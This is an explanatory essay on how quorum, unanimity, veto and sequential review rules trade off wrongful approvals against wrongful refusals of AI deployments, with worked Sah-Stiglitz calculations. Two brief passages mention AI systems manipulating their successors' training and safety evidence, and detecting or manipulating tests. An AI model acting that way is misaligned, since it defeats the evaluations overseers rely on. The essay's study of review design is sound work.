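# Approval structures for AI deployments: how quorum, unanimity, veto and sequential review affect wrongful approvals

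## What an approval structure is and which errors it can make

An approval structure is how several people or bodies reach one decision about whether something may go ahead. It consists of the reviewers, what each of them sees, the order in which they act, and the rule that combines their judgments into a single yes or no. Drug regulators, investment funds and companies that build large AI models all have approval structures. The structure matters because the same people, given the same evidence about an AI system, can approve it under one rule and refuse it under another.

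### The decision under review

The most familiar deployment decision is public release. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on developers of the largest AI models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access that a developer gives an outsider mainly to test the model.

Release to selected customers is a smaller step, and in 2026 it became common for the strongest models. In June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic got permission to return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In September, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted release rather than a public one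 (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason to review this use too: a misaligned system used heavily at an AI company could have the chance to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. California's law excludes internal use from its definition of "deploy", but it still requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

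"Safe enough" describes a proposed deployment rather than a model, so the same model can get different verdicts. A model that is good at finding software flaws may be safe enough to release to a few dozen vetted security teams but unsafe to release to the public. If a public release fails review, the developer can propose a restricted one, which the reviewers then assess as a separate proposal.

### Why several reviewers

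The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built the simplest models of collective approval, which start from the premise that everybody makes mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) observe in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that people hesitate to leave important decisions to one individual. Sah (1991) explains in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that people make mistakes because they have time to extract only part of the relevant information from the raw data, because a slower decision may be better but worth less when it arrives, and because they have biases they cannot see in themselves. A second reviewer may notice what the first one missed. Reviewers of AI models also differ in expertise, since someone who can judge whether a model would help make a pathogen may know little about network security.

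Another reason is that a developer gains from releasing its product, so it helps to have a reviewer who does not. Anthropic, for instance, bars the organisations that review its risk reports from holding a financial interest in the company. Some form of oversight is now standard in developers' written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, found accountability provisions in all twelve and conditions for halting a planned deployment in nine.

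Sah and Stiglitz argue that reviewers cannot share everything they know, which is why a group needs a rule for counting votes instead of simply working out the best answer together. In their models, each reviewer reduces a large amount of reading and judgment to an approval or a disapproval, and the others see only that signal. Members of real review boards talk more than this, but most of what a specialist knows still stays with the specialist. To that extent, the result depends on how the structure combines the verdicts.

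### Two ways to be wrong

A wrongful approval is the approval of an unsafe deployment, and a wrongful refusal is the refusal of one that is safe enough. Delaying the approval of a safe system is a partial wrongful refusal, because nobody benefits from the system during the delay.

For a given set of reviewers, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A single reviewer, for example, might give every candidate a safety score and approve those above a cutoff. Safe systems tend to score higher, but the evidence is noisy, so some unsafe systems outscore some safe ones. If the reviewer raises the cutoff, fewer unsafe systems get through, but more safe ones fail. A reviewer can eliminate wrongful approvals by refusing everything. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) make this point in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* about the US Food and Drug Administration and the statistical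 tests behind its decisions on new drugs.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, as when a drug trial enrols more patients. In an approval structure, more or better reviewers can do the same, provided that the rule changes to suit their number. Sah and Stiglitz say that if evaluation cost nothing, an organisation could reach error-free decisions just by adding evaluators. Sah later qualified this claim because people distort information when they pass it on, so even free reviewers might not produce a perfect decision. The result also requires reviewers to make mistakes independently of one another, which is hard to achieve when they read the same test reports.

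Wrongful approvals probably attract more attention than wrongful refusals, because the people whom a missing product would have helped rarely know who they are. According to an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, the press and Congress notice when the FDA approves a bad product, but the media usually ignore the refusal or delay of a good one. The piece argues for laxer regulation and doesn't adequately support its further claim that wrongful refusals are far more common at the agency.

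Papers differ on whether a wrongful approval is a Type I or a Type II error. In statistics, a Type I error is rejecting a starting assumption that is true, and a Type II error is keeping one that is false, so the label depends on the starting assumption. Drug trials start from the assumption that the drug does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo therefore call the approval of an ineffective therapy a Type I error, as do Chaudhuri and Lo, writing on the ethics of authorising medical products. Sah and Stiglitz call the approval of a bad project a Type II error. People disagree about whether to assume that an AI system is safe until shown dangerous or dangerous until shown safe, so the numbered labels would be confusing here. The meanings of "wrongful approval" and "wrongful refusal" don't depend on the starting assumption.

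### Four designs, three reviewers

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public, and three people must each vote yes or no on the proposal. Ana ran the safety tests, Ben is responsible for security, and Chloe is an evaluator from outside the company. Organisations usually combine such votes in one of four ways.

Under a quorum rule, the deployment goes ahead if at least *k* of the *n* reviewers approve, for example two of three. ("Quorum" here means the number of approvals required, not the number of members who must attend a meeting.) Under a unanimity rule, all *n* must approve. A veto-holder is a reviewer whose refusal blocks the deployment even if all the others approve. A veto must be combined with another rule that determines what happens when the veto-holder doesn't object. In the table below, Ana holds the veto, and the deployment also needs two approvals out of three.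 In a sequential review, the reviewers act one after another, and later reviewers may see what earlier ones decided. The table shows the strict form, in which each reviewer must approve before the next one looks.

| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Quorum, two of three | Quorum plus Ana's veto | Unanimity | Sequence: Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | approved | approved | approved | approved |
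| yes | yes | no | approved | approved | refused | refused by Chloe |
| yes | no | yes | approved | approved | refused | refused by Ben; Chloe never looks |
| no | yes | yes | approved | refused | refused | refused by Ana; nobody else looks |
| one yes, or none | | | refused | refused | refused | refused at the first no |

Three people can vote in eight ways. The quorum leads to approval in four of them, the quorum with a veto in three, and unanimity in one. Any combination that passes under one of these rules also passes under the less strict ones. If the votes stay the same, moving from quorum to veto to unanimity can therefore only remove approvals. Some of the lost approvals would have been wrongful and some right, so the two errors trade off against each other.

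That trade-off holds only usually, because some changes make a structure neither stricter nor laxer. If the veto moves from Ana to Ben, for example, the structure starts approving cases where only Ana votes against and stops approving those where only Ben does. If Ben is the better judge, this change can reduce both errors.

The sequence in the last column approves exactly what unanimity approves. Sah and Stiglitz call such a chain, in which every level must approve, a hierarchy. In their paper *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the upper levels of a hierarchy review only what the lower levels send up, whereas every member of a committee reviews every project. Later reviewers in a sequence can also know that others have already approved the proposal. Chloe sees it after two colleagues have approved it and may read it less sceptically for that reason, though the table assumes that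 she does not.

Sequential review is not necessarily strict. Suppose that Ben can overrule Ana's refusal, and Chloe can overrule Ben's. The same three people in the same order now approve anything that at least one of them favors, which covers seven of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes. Sah and Stiglitz call an arrangement in which any one unit can approve a project a polyarchy. It gives rejected projects another review, whereas a hierarchy gives approved projects another review. A developer that can choose among several approving bodies, and needs a yes from only one, is in effect working within a polyarchy, even though nobody would design the release process for a dangerous model that way.

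### Error rates and the loss ratio

Comparing the designs numerically requires two probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that a single reviewer approves a safe system, and *b* the probability that the same reviewer approves an unsafe one. A useful reviewer has a higher *a* than *b*. The running example sets *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.2, so on average the reviewer wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 safe systems and wrongly approves 20 of every 100 unsafe ones. These values are only illustrative. No one has measured *a* and *b* for the people who decide on AI deployments.

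The share of approved systems that are unsafe is easily confused with *b*, but it also depends on how many of the systems submitted for review are unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, the reviewer approves 810 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, so about 2.4 percent of the approvals are wrongful. If 500 are unsafe, a reviewer with the same error rates approves 450 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, so about 18 percent of the approvals are wrongful.

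How strict a rule should be depends on one more quantity, the loss ratio. This is the share of candidates that are unsafe times the loss from a wrongful approval, divided by the share that are safe times the gain from a correct approval. If one candidate in ten is unsafe and a wrongful approval loses nine times what a correct approval gains, the loss ratio is 1, and approving everything without review would break even on average. If a wrongful approval loses ninety times as much, the ratio is 10. A high loss ratio is a reason for a stricter rule, a low one for a laxer rule, and a very low one for no review at all.

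In a study of drug approval, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated, disease by disease, what chance of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the total harm to present and future patients. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the figure was 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 percent. The customary limit of 2.5 percent was thus far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

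Nobody knows the loss ratio for AI systems, and people who agree on all the test results can still disagree about it by a large factor. The basic models leave out this difficulty. Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members of an organisation want the same thing and differ only in their judgment of the facts. In a real split vote, Ana may oppose approval because she thinks the AI system is more dangerous than Ben does, or because she agrees with him about the danger but gives it more weight.

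### Why it is hard to know afterwards

A deployment can be unsafe even if it never hurts anybody. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, through a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. If a model carrying such a risk stays on the market for two years and no one misuses it, the approval was still wrongful, even though the record looks like a success. Harm doesn't prove that an approval was wrong either, since "safe enough" allows for some risk and even a small risk sometimes results in harm.

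Refusals are harder still to check, because nobody sees what the refused system would have done. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of releasing them, to comply with a US government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Officials feared that hackers could use such models' skill at finding software flaws to attack critical networks. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). While a model is offline, nobody can observe its use to find out which side is right.

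A cautious release also makes it harder to judge whether the release decision was right. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but that unforeseen risks remained, especially if someone combined the model with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. A few weeks without incident among vetted customers are weak evidence of what would have happened after an immediate public release. More testing beforehand may not settle the question either. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which would make a clean result weaker evidence than it looks.

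Some records are starting to accumulate. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and from 2027 a state office will publish anonymised annual summaries. These will cover harm and near-harm from models in use, but not safe systems that were held back. Anthropic has committed to reviewing whether its decisions on certain internal deployments still look reasonable in light of new information. Those reviews come closer to a count of wrongful approvals, although the company will be judging its own decisions.

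Most evidence on approval structures is indirect. In mathematical models, researchers assume error rates and calculate how each approval rule changes them. Experiments with people and tests of AI reviewers can use cases with known right answers. Institutions that approve drugs, treatments and investments have long records of their decisions, including outcomes for at least the things they approved. For AI deployments, the evidence consists of written rules from developers and governments, and reports of individual cases.

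## Screening models: how the rule turns individual errors into collective ones

A screening model consists of each reviewer's chance of approving a proposal and the rule that combines their verdicts. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) gives a simple example. If two people each have a 50 percent chance of approving a project, and both must agree, the project has a 25 percent chance of going ahead. Sah and Stiglitz do this calculation separately for good and bad projects, which shows how a rule affects both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals.

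### From one reviewer's errors to the panel's

In their model, *n* equally able reviewers vote independently on a project that is either good or bad, under a quorum of *k*. Let *p* be the chance that a single reviewer says yes, so that *p* equals *a* for a safe system and *b* for an unsafe one. The chance that the panel approves is then

P(at least *k* of *n* approve) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

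where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. Take an unsafe system, three reviewers and the running example's *b* of 0.2. Exactly two reviewers can say yes in three ways, each with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, which makes 0.096. All three say yes with probability 0.008. So an unsafe system gets past a two-of-three panel with probability 0.104.

The table gives the results for each quorum. The last two columns assume 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are safe and 100 unsafe.

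| Rule | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Wrongful approvals per 1,000 candidates | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 90% | 20 | 90 |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 99.9% | 48.8 | 0.9 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.8% | 72.9% | 0.8 | 243.9 |

A two-of-three rule approves fewer unsafe systems and rejects fewer safe ones than a single reviewer. Unanimity is far better at stopping unsafe systems, but it rejects more than a quarter of the safe ones, even though each reviewer alone would reject only a tenth.

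### Finding the best quorum

Moving from two of three to unanimity prevents 9.6 wrongful approvals per 1,000 candidates and adds 218.7 wrongful refusals. The organisation rejects about 23 more safe systems for every additional unsafe one it stops, so the move is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than about 23 times as much harm as a correct approval does good. The loss ratio already accounts for the nine-to-one mix of safe and unsafe candidates, so the threshold for that ratio is 0.243 ÷ 0.096, or about 2.53.

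Treating votes as evidence gives the same number. A safe system is 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to get a yes from any given reviewer (0.9 against 0.2), and an unsafe system is 8 times as likely to get a no (0.8 against 0.1). Two yeses and a no therefore favor safety by a factor of 4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or 2.53. If the loss ratio is above 2.53, a two-to-one vote isn't strong enough evidence to justify deployment. Sah's general principle is that the best quorum is the smallest number of approvals at which the project's expected payoff turns positive.

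Three yeses favor safety by a factor of about 91, one yes and two noes by only 0.07, and three noes by 0.002. For three reviewers, then:

- below a loss ratio of 0.002, approve everything without review;
- from 0.002 to 0.07, one yes is enough;
- from 0.07 to 2.53, require two;
- from 2.53 to 91, require all three.

When the ratio is above 91, even a unanimous panel isn't reliable enough, and the organisation should refuse everything or find more reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some rule makes a profit. The case matters more for AI deployment, where someone who thinks a wrongful approval could be catastrophic may well put the ratio that high.

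The wrong quorum can leave an organisation worse off than approving nothing. At a loss ratio of 10, requiring two of three reviewers to approve loses money on average, while requiring all three to approve makes a gain.

Sah also gives a formula that works for any panel size. Calculate

*K* = [ln(loss ratio) + *n* × ln((1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*))] ÷ ln[*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *a*))]

and take the next whole number above *K*, staying between 0 and *n*. In the running example this comes to (ln(loss ratio) + 2.08*n*) ÷ 3.58. Five reviewers and a loss ratio of 10 give a *K* of 3.54, so the best quorum is four of five.

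### Worse candidates, larger panels, better reviewers

Most of Sah and Stiglitz's results about committees follow from the formula. If more candidates are unsafe, or the unsafe ones do more damage, the loss ratio rises and so does the best quorum. If reviewers' two error rates are equal and the loss ratio is 1, simple majority is best.

A larger panel needs a larger quorum, but the quorum should grow more slowly than the panel, by about 0.58 for each added reviewer in the running example. An organisation that adds reviewers without raising the quorum unintentionally makes its review laxer. Going from a two-of-three panel to a two-of-five panel raises the share of unsafe systems approved from 10 percent to 26 percent. Adding reviewers while requiring unanimity makes review stricter, and a panel of five would refuse 41 percent of safe systems.

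With the right quorum, extra reviewers can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A four-of-five rule approves 0.7 percent of unsafe systems and 92 percent of safe ones, which beats unanimity among three reviewers on both measures. This seems to me the most useful result in the model for anyone considering unanimity, since a slightly larger panel that tolerates one dissenter gives about the same protection with far fewer wrongful refusals.

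The larger panel requires two more reviews per candidate. At a loss ratio of 10, with nine in ten candidates safe, it is worthwhile if each review costs less than about 9 percent of the gain from a correct approval.

Sah and Stiglitz find that as reviewers become more expensive, the best panel size and the best quorum both shrink, but the panel size shrinks by more. An organisation that can afford only a few reviewers should therefore tolerate fewer dissenters.

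They also show that when the two error rates are equal, the best rule moves towards simple majority as reviewers improve. For example, if the loss ratio is 5 and each of three reviewers is right 80 percent of the time, unanimity is best, because a two-to-one vote to approve favors safety by a factor of only 4. If each is right 90 percent of the time, the same vote favors safety by a factor of 9, which exceeds the loss ratio, so two of three is enough.

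Even when reviews are free, adding reviewers brings a panel close to perfect decisions only if the required share of yeses lies between *b* and *a*, which are 20 and 90 percent in the running example. Unanimity requires 100 percent, so a large panel under that rule refuses nearly everything, while a large panel that needs only one yes approves nearly everything.

### A second chance or a second hurdle

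*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares a hierarchy, in which two reviewers must both approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which approval by either is enough. The polyarchy approves more good projects and more bad ones, unless the reviewers are perfect. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that a reviewer approves a good project and a bad one. If good and bad projects are equally common and the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one, the polyarchy earns more when *a* + *b* is less than 1, and the hierarchy earns more when it is greater.

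They thought the conditions favoring polyarchy were the more plausible ones. They had whole economies in mind, where many firms can each try an idea, and their argument relied on reviewers approving an average project less than half the time. But in the running example, the reviewers approve 90 percent of safe systems, *a* + *b* is 1.1, and the hierarchy does better at any loss ratio above 0.56. So the general case for polyarchy doesn't apply to reviewers who approve most of what they see.

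The approval structure can also change what people submit. Sah and Stiglitz assume that inventors gain when a project wins approval and so put their effort into projects likely to pass. With two reviewers from the running example, a safe system is about 20 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a hierarchy, but less than 3 times as likely to pass a polyarchy. A developer who can choose which to build has more reason to build the safe one under the hierarchy. This argument for strictness, which the error rates alone don't capture, could fail if a strict process refuses so many safe systems that careful developers stop applying.

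### Reviewing in sequence: fewer reviews, more delay

A chain of three reviewers who must all approve has the same error rates as a unanimous panel but needs fewer reviews, because the process stops at the first rejection. Every candidate gets one review, a share *p* get a second and a share *p*² get a third. The average is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 reviews for an unsafe system and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for a safe one, compared with 3 when the panel votes simultaneously.

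How much this saves depends on the share of candidates that are safe. If 90 percent are safe, the chain does about 2,560 reviews per 1,000 candidates instead of 3,000, a saving of 15 percent. If half are unsafe, it saves 34 percent. A two-of-three quorum can also save reviews by calling on its third member only when the first two disagree. It would then need between 2.2 and 2.3 reviews per candidate on average.

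Sequential review is slower than simultaneous review. If each review takes two weeks, three simultaneous reviews take two weeks and a chain of three takes six. Every approved system has gone through all three stages, so the systems that the organisation wants to deploy face the full delay. Sah and Stiglitz note that a project can lose value while it waits, especially if competitors are working on the same thing, as in a patent race. On their assumptions, a hierarchy has the highest delay costs and a committee the lowest, although a committee whose members take a long time to confer would lose some of that advantage.

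The best length for a chain depends on the loss ratio. In the running example, ignoring review costs, it is two reviewers at a loss ratio of 1, three at 10 and five at 100. Higher review costs make the best chain shorter. Koh (1994), in *Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, showed that the best length stays finite even if reviewers adjust their standards to suit the chain. As the chain gets longer, each reviewer has to become more lenient so that good projects still get approved, until one reviewer's approval carries almost no information.

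### Second attempts

The models assume that no reviewer sees the same project twice, but in practice a developer can often try again after a refusal. Koh's example of a polyarchy is academic publishing, where a paper that one journal rejects can go to another. Second chances can rescue good work. Sah recalls that two journals rejected Black and Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options before one of them later accepted it.

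To extend the model, suppose a developer can submit an unchanged system up to five times and each attempt gets a fresh, independent review. If the chance of approval in one attempt is *h*, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − (1 − *h*)^5.

| | Unsafe, one attempt | Unsafe, five attempts | Safe, one attempt | Safe, five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 42.3% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
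| Unanimity of three | 0.8% | 3.9% | 72.9% | 99.9% |

Repeated attempts badly weaken the two-of-three rule. It already approved nearly all safe systems, so the extra attempts mostly help unsafe ones, and by the seventh attempt an unsafe system is more likely than not to have been approved. Under unanimity, it would take 87 attempts to reach that point. Unanimity with five attempts also makes fewer errors of both kinds than two of three with one attempt, because a safe system that fails once will probably pass the next time. However, it requires a lot of work, since an unsafe system uses almost 15 reviews on average.

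Later reviewers can treat an earlier refusal as evidence that a system is unsafe. Of 1,000 candidates, a two-of-three panel refuses about 25 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones, so 78 percent of resubmitted systems are unsafe, compared with 10 percent of the original candidates. The loss ratio for resubmitted systems is 32 times what it was at the start, so if two of three was right for the first attempt at a loss ratio of 1, unanimity is right for the second. With unanimity in the second round, 99.2 percent of safe systems and 11.1 percent of unsafe ones pass within the two rounds. Using two of three again would let 19.7 percent of the unsafe ones pass.

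This only works if the second panel knows about the refusal. Sah and Stiglitz noted that firms in a polyarchy could apply different standards to new and previously rejected projects if they labelled their rejects. A developer can escape the stricter standard by taking a refused system to another approving body without disclosing the refusal.

The five-attempt figures are a worst case in one respect, because reviewers who see the same evidence again tend to give the same answer. A developer may also fix the problem between attempts, which makes the system a new candidate with a better chance of being safe. But if the developer has only learned what persuades the reviewers, the chance of a wrongful approval could rise with each attempt.

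### Mixed structures

Real organisations combine these forms. A junior reviewer may screen proposals for a committee, or two departments may each have the power to approve. In *Context and Aggregation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021) describe hierarchies and polyarchies as building blocks for any organisational form. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) showed how to analyse the whole range between these two extremes and proved how to build the most reliable structure from a given number of people. They applied the method to a bank.

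Suppose that Dan joins Ana, Ben and Chloe, with the same error rates. The four of them could work in any of these ways:

| Structure | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of four | 18.1% | 99.6% |
| Two pairs: approval if Ana and Ben agree, or if Chloe and Dan agree | 7.8% | 96.4% |
| Three of four | 2.7% | 94.8% |
| Ana screens, then two of the other three must approve | 2.1% | 87.5% |
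| Unanimity of four | 0.2% | 65.6% |

The mixed structures fill the gaps between the plain quorums, but whatever the loss ratio, one of the plain quorums does at least as well, because the reviewers are interchangeable. The two-pair structure, for example, approves a system that only Ana and Ben favor and refuses one that only Ana and Chloe favor, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases. With identical, independent reviewers and no review costs, a well-chosen complex committee can therefore match the best simple one but not beat it. Sah and Stiglitz had reasoned that it could do better, or at least no worse.

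Mixed structures can be worthwhile when those conditions don't hold. Putting Ana first cuts the average number of reviews for an unsafe system from 4 to 1.6. Reviewers may also know different things, so that it matters which of them approved. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that many organisations stay simple anyway, partly because a complex structure that suits one set of candidates may do badly when the candidates change. This is a reasonable concern for AI deployment, where nobody knows the loss ratio and the systems under review change every few months.

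Csaszar (2009), in the thesis *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance*, extended the two-reviewer model to any number of people and found that some structures are worse than others under any loss ratio. The rest form an "efficient frontier", along which an organisation can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Csaszar (2013), in *An Efficient Frontier in Organization Design*, mapped these trade-offs further, and Csaszar (2012) ran the first large-sample test of the Sah-Stiglitz model.

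Adding a reviewer can increase wrongful approvals if somebody else settles the split votes. Perri (2014), in *Economics of Promotion & Tenure Committees*, considered universities where faculty committees make recommendations and administrators decide. The administrators follow a single committee, or two committees that agree, but sometimes approve a candidate when the committees are split. With the running example's error rates, one reviewer approves 20 percent of unsafe systems. Two reviewers both approve 4 percent and split on 32 percent. If the person in charge approves more than half of the split cases, the process approves more than 20 percent of unsafe systems, which is worse than using one reviewer. An organisation that adds a review stage therefore needs to decide what happens when the stages disagree.

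### What the model holds fixed

All these figures assume that *a* and *b* stay the same when the rule changes, but reviewers may become more lenient when they know that others will check their work. Sah and Stiglitz defend the assumption by showing that, under simple conditions, a reviewer does better to follow their own judgment than to vote against it. That comparison leaves out a reviewer who always votes yes. *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* offers a better defence for organisations that choose their size and quorum together, since the best personal standard for their reviewers then depends only on expertise. The standard should shift when something prevents that choice, such as a law that requires unanimity. In an experiment by Christensen and colleagues, evaluators adjusted their behaviour in hierarchies, but generally not in polyarchies.

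These figures depend even more on the reviewers making errors independently. Unanimity lowers the wrongful approval rate to 0.8 percent only because all three reviewers must make separate mistakes on the same system. If the three always agreed, they would approve 20 percent of unsafe systems, the same share as a single reviewer.

Restricting votes to yes or no also discards information. If Ben votes no because the documentation is thin, his vote counts the same as it would if he had found a way to steal the model's weights. A panel could instead average its members' probability estimates, or let whoever knows most about the disputed point decide. *Organizational Decision Making* (Csaszar and Eggers, 2013) compared both methods with majority voting and with decisions by one individual, and found that how well each performs depends on the breadth of knowledge within the firm.

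## Veto-holders and specialist reviewers

Reviewers differ in how often they are right and in which dangers they can recognise, and either difference can justify giving one of them a veto. If reviewers were interchangeable, there would be little reason to give one more say than the others.

### A veto among equals

Suppose that Ana holds a veto, that the deployment also needs a yes from Ben or Chloe, and that all three have the error rates of the running example. Ana approves an unsafe system with probability 0.2, and at least one of the other two approves it with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so it passes with probability 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. A safe system passes with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Both probabilities lie between those for two of three (0.104 for an unsafe system and 0.972 for a safe one) and those for unanimity (0.008 and 0.729).

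Compared with two of three, the veto changes the outcome only when Ana refuses and both colleagues approve. Per 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are unsafe, it prevents 3.2 wrongful approvals and adds 72.9 wrongful refusals. That is about 23 refusals for each approval prevented, the same rate as for the move to full unanimity. Anyone who accepts this rate for Ana's veto should therefore want Ben and Chloe to have vetoes too. Unanimity does better than the single veto when the loss ratio is above 2.53, and two of three does better when it is below.

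### Weights for unequal reviewers

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) show how much each vote should count when reviewers share a goal but differ in ability. If a reviewer is right with probability *p*, the best weight is proportional to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplication, which the logarithm turns into addition. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so the first reviewer's vote counts for more than five of the second's.

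Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent. A simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than leaving the decision to one of the better members. Weighting the votes suitably raises the group's accuracy to 92.7 percent. Under those weights, the two better members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

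Sometimes the best rule is to let one member decide alone, as when three members have accuracies of 55, 60 and 70 percent and the third should make the decision. If the first member improves to 65 percent, simple majority becomes best. The third member's weight, which depends only on that member's own accuracy, stays the same but no longer exceeds the other two weights combined.

An organisation rarely knows its reviewers' accuracy, but rough estimates may be enough. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) considers five experts with accuracies of 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 percent. The best rule is to follow the most accurate expert alone, which gives 90 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for simple majority. A chair who badly misjudges the experts' accuracy, and so gives them weights that are much too similar, still gets 89.8 percent. Inaccurate weights can work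 well if nearly the same combinations of votes win as under the best rule.

These results treat the two possible errors alike. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the general rule, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, give a proof that covers unequal costs and reviewers who are better at recognising one kind of case than the other. In the notation used here, each reviewer's weight is

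ln[*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *a*))]

and the group should approve if the weights of those voting yes add up to at least

ln(loss ratio) + the sum, over all reviewers, of ln[(1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*)].

For identical reviewers this reduces to Sah's formula for the best quorum.

### When a veto is the best rule

A reviewer should have a veto when everyone else's weights together fall short of the threshold for approval. If wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections matter equally, and each reviewer is equally good at spotting safe and unsafe systems, the threshold is half the total weight. A reviewer who deserves a veto then outweighs all the others combined and could decide alone with the same result. The threshold rises as wrongful approvals become worse relative to wrongful rejections, so a reviewer needs a smaller advantage in skill to deserve a veto.

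Suppose Ana improves until she correctly judges 95 percent of safe systems and 95 percent of unsafe ones, while Ben and Chloe stay as they were. Her weight is now 5.89, and theirs are still 3.58 each. At a loss ratio of 5, the threshold is 8.71. Ben and Chloe together reach 7.17, so they can't approve a system without her, but Ana and either colleague reach 9.47. The best rule therefore gives Ana a veto and requires approval from at least one colleague.

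| Rule, with a more accurate Ana | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Net gain at a loss ratio of 5, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana alone | 5.0% | 95.0% | 70% |
| Two of three | 5.6% | 98.1% | 70% |
| Ana's veto plus one colleague | 1.8% | 94.1% | 85% |
| Unanimity | 0.2% | 77.0% | 76% |

The veto remains the best rule for loss ratios between about 1.1 and 10.7. Unanimity is best above that range, and two of three is best just below it.

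A reviewer's suitability for a veto depends on which errors they make, as well as how many. A veto is justified when a refusal is strong evidence of danger, measured by the chance that the reviewer refuses an unsafe system divided by the chance that they refuse a safe one, (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*). A reviewer who misses half of all unsafe systems but refuses only one safe system in a thousand is a good candidate, because their refusal multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 500. A reviewer who catches 95 percent of unsafe systems but also refuses 70 percent of safe ones is a bad candidate, because their refusal multiplies those odds by less than 1.4. Organisations may be tempted to give the veto to their most cautious reviewer, who could easily be of the second type.

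Reviewers may also be very sure in some cases and unsure in others. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, show that when every member must be able to block a decision, majority rules with veto power are better for everyone than the usual unanimity rules. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, they recommended a version in which a member can abstain without blocking. A reviewer who thinks the documentation is thin could then withhold approval and save the veto for a serious flaw.

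### Specialists who each watch for one hazard

The calculations above assume that each reviewer has some chance of noticing whatever is wrong. Suppose instead that Ana can judge only whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, Ben only whether it would help with cyberattacks, and Chloe only whether it would deceive its operators. The model under review would help someone make a pathogen but is harmless in the other two ways. Ana approves it with probability 0.2. Ben and Chloe correctly find nothing wrong in their own areas, and each approves it with probability 0.9.

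Under a two-of-three rule, the model passes if Ben and Chloe both approve (0.81), or if exactly one of them and Ana approve (0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036), for a total probability of 0.846. If any specialist can block, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. Safe models pass 97.2 percent of the time under the first rule and 72.9 percent under the second.

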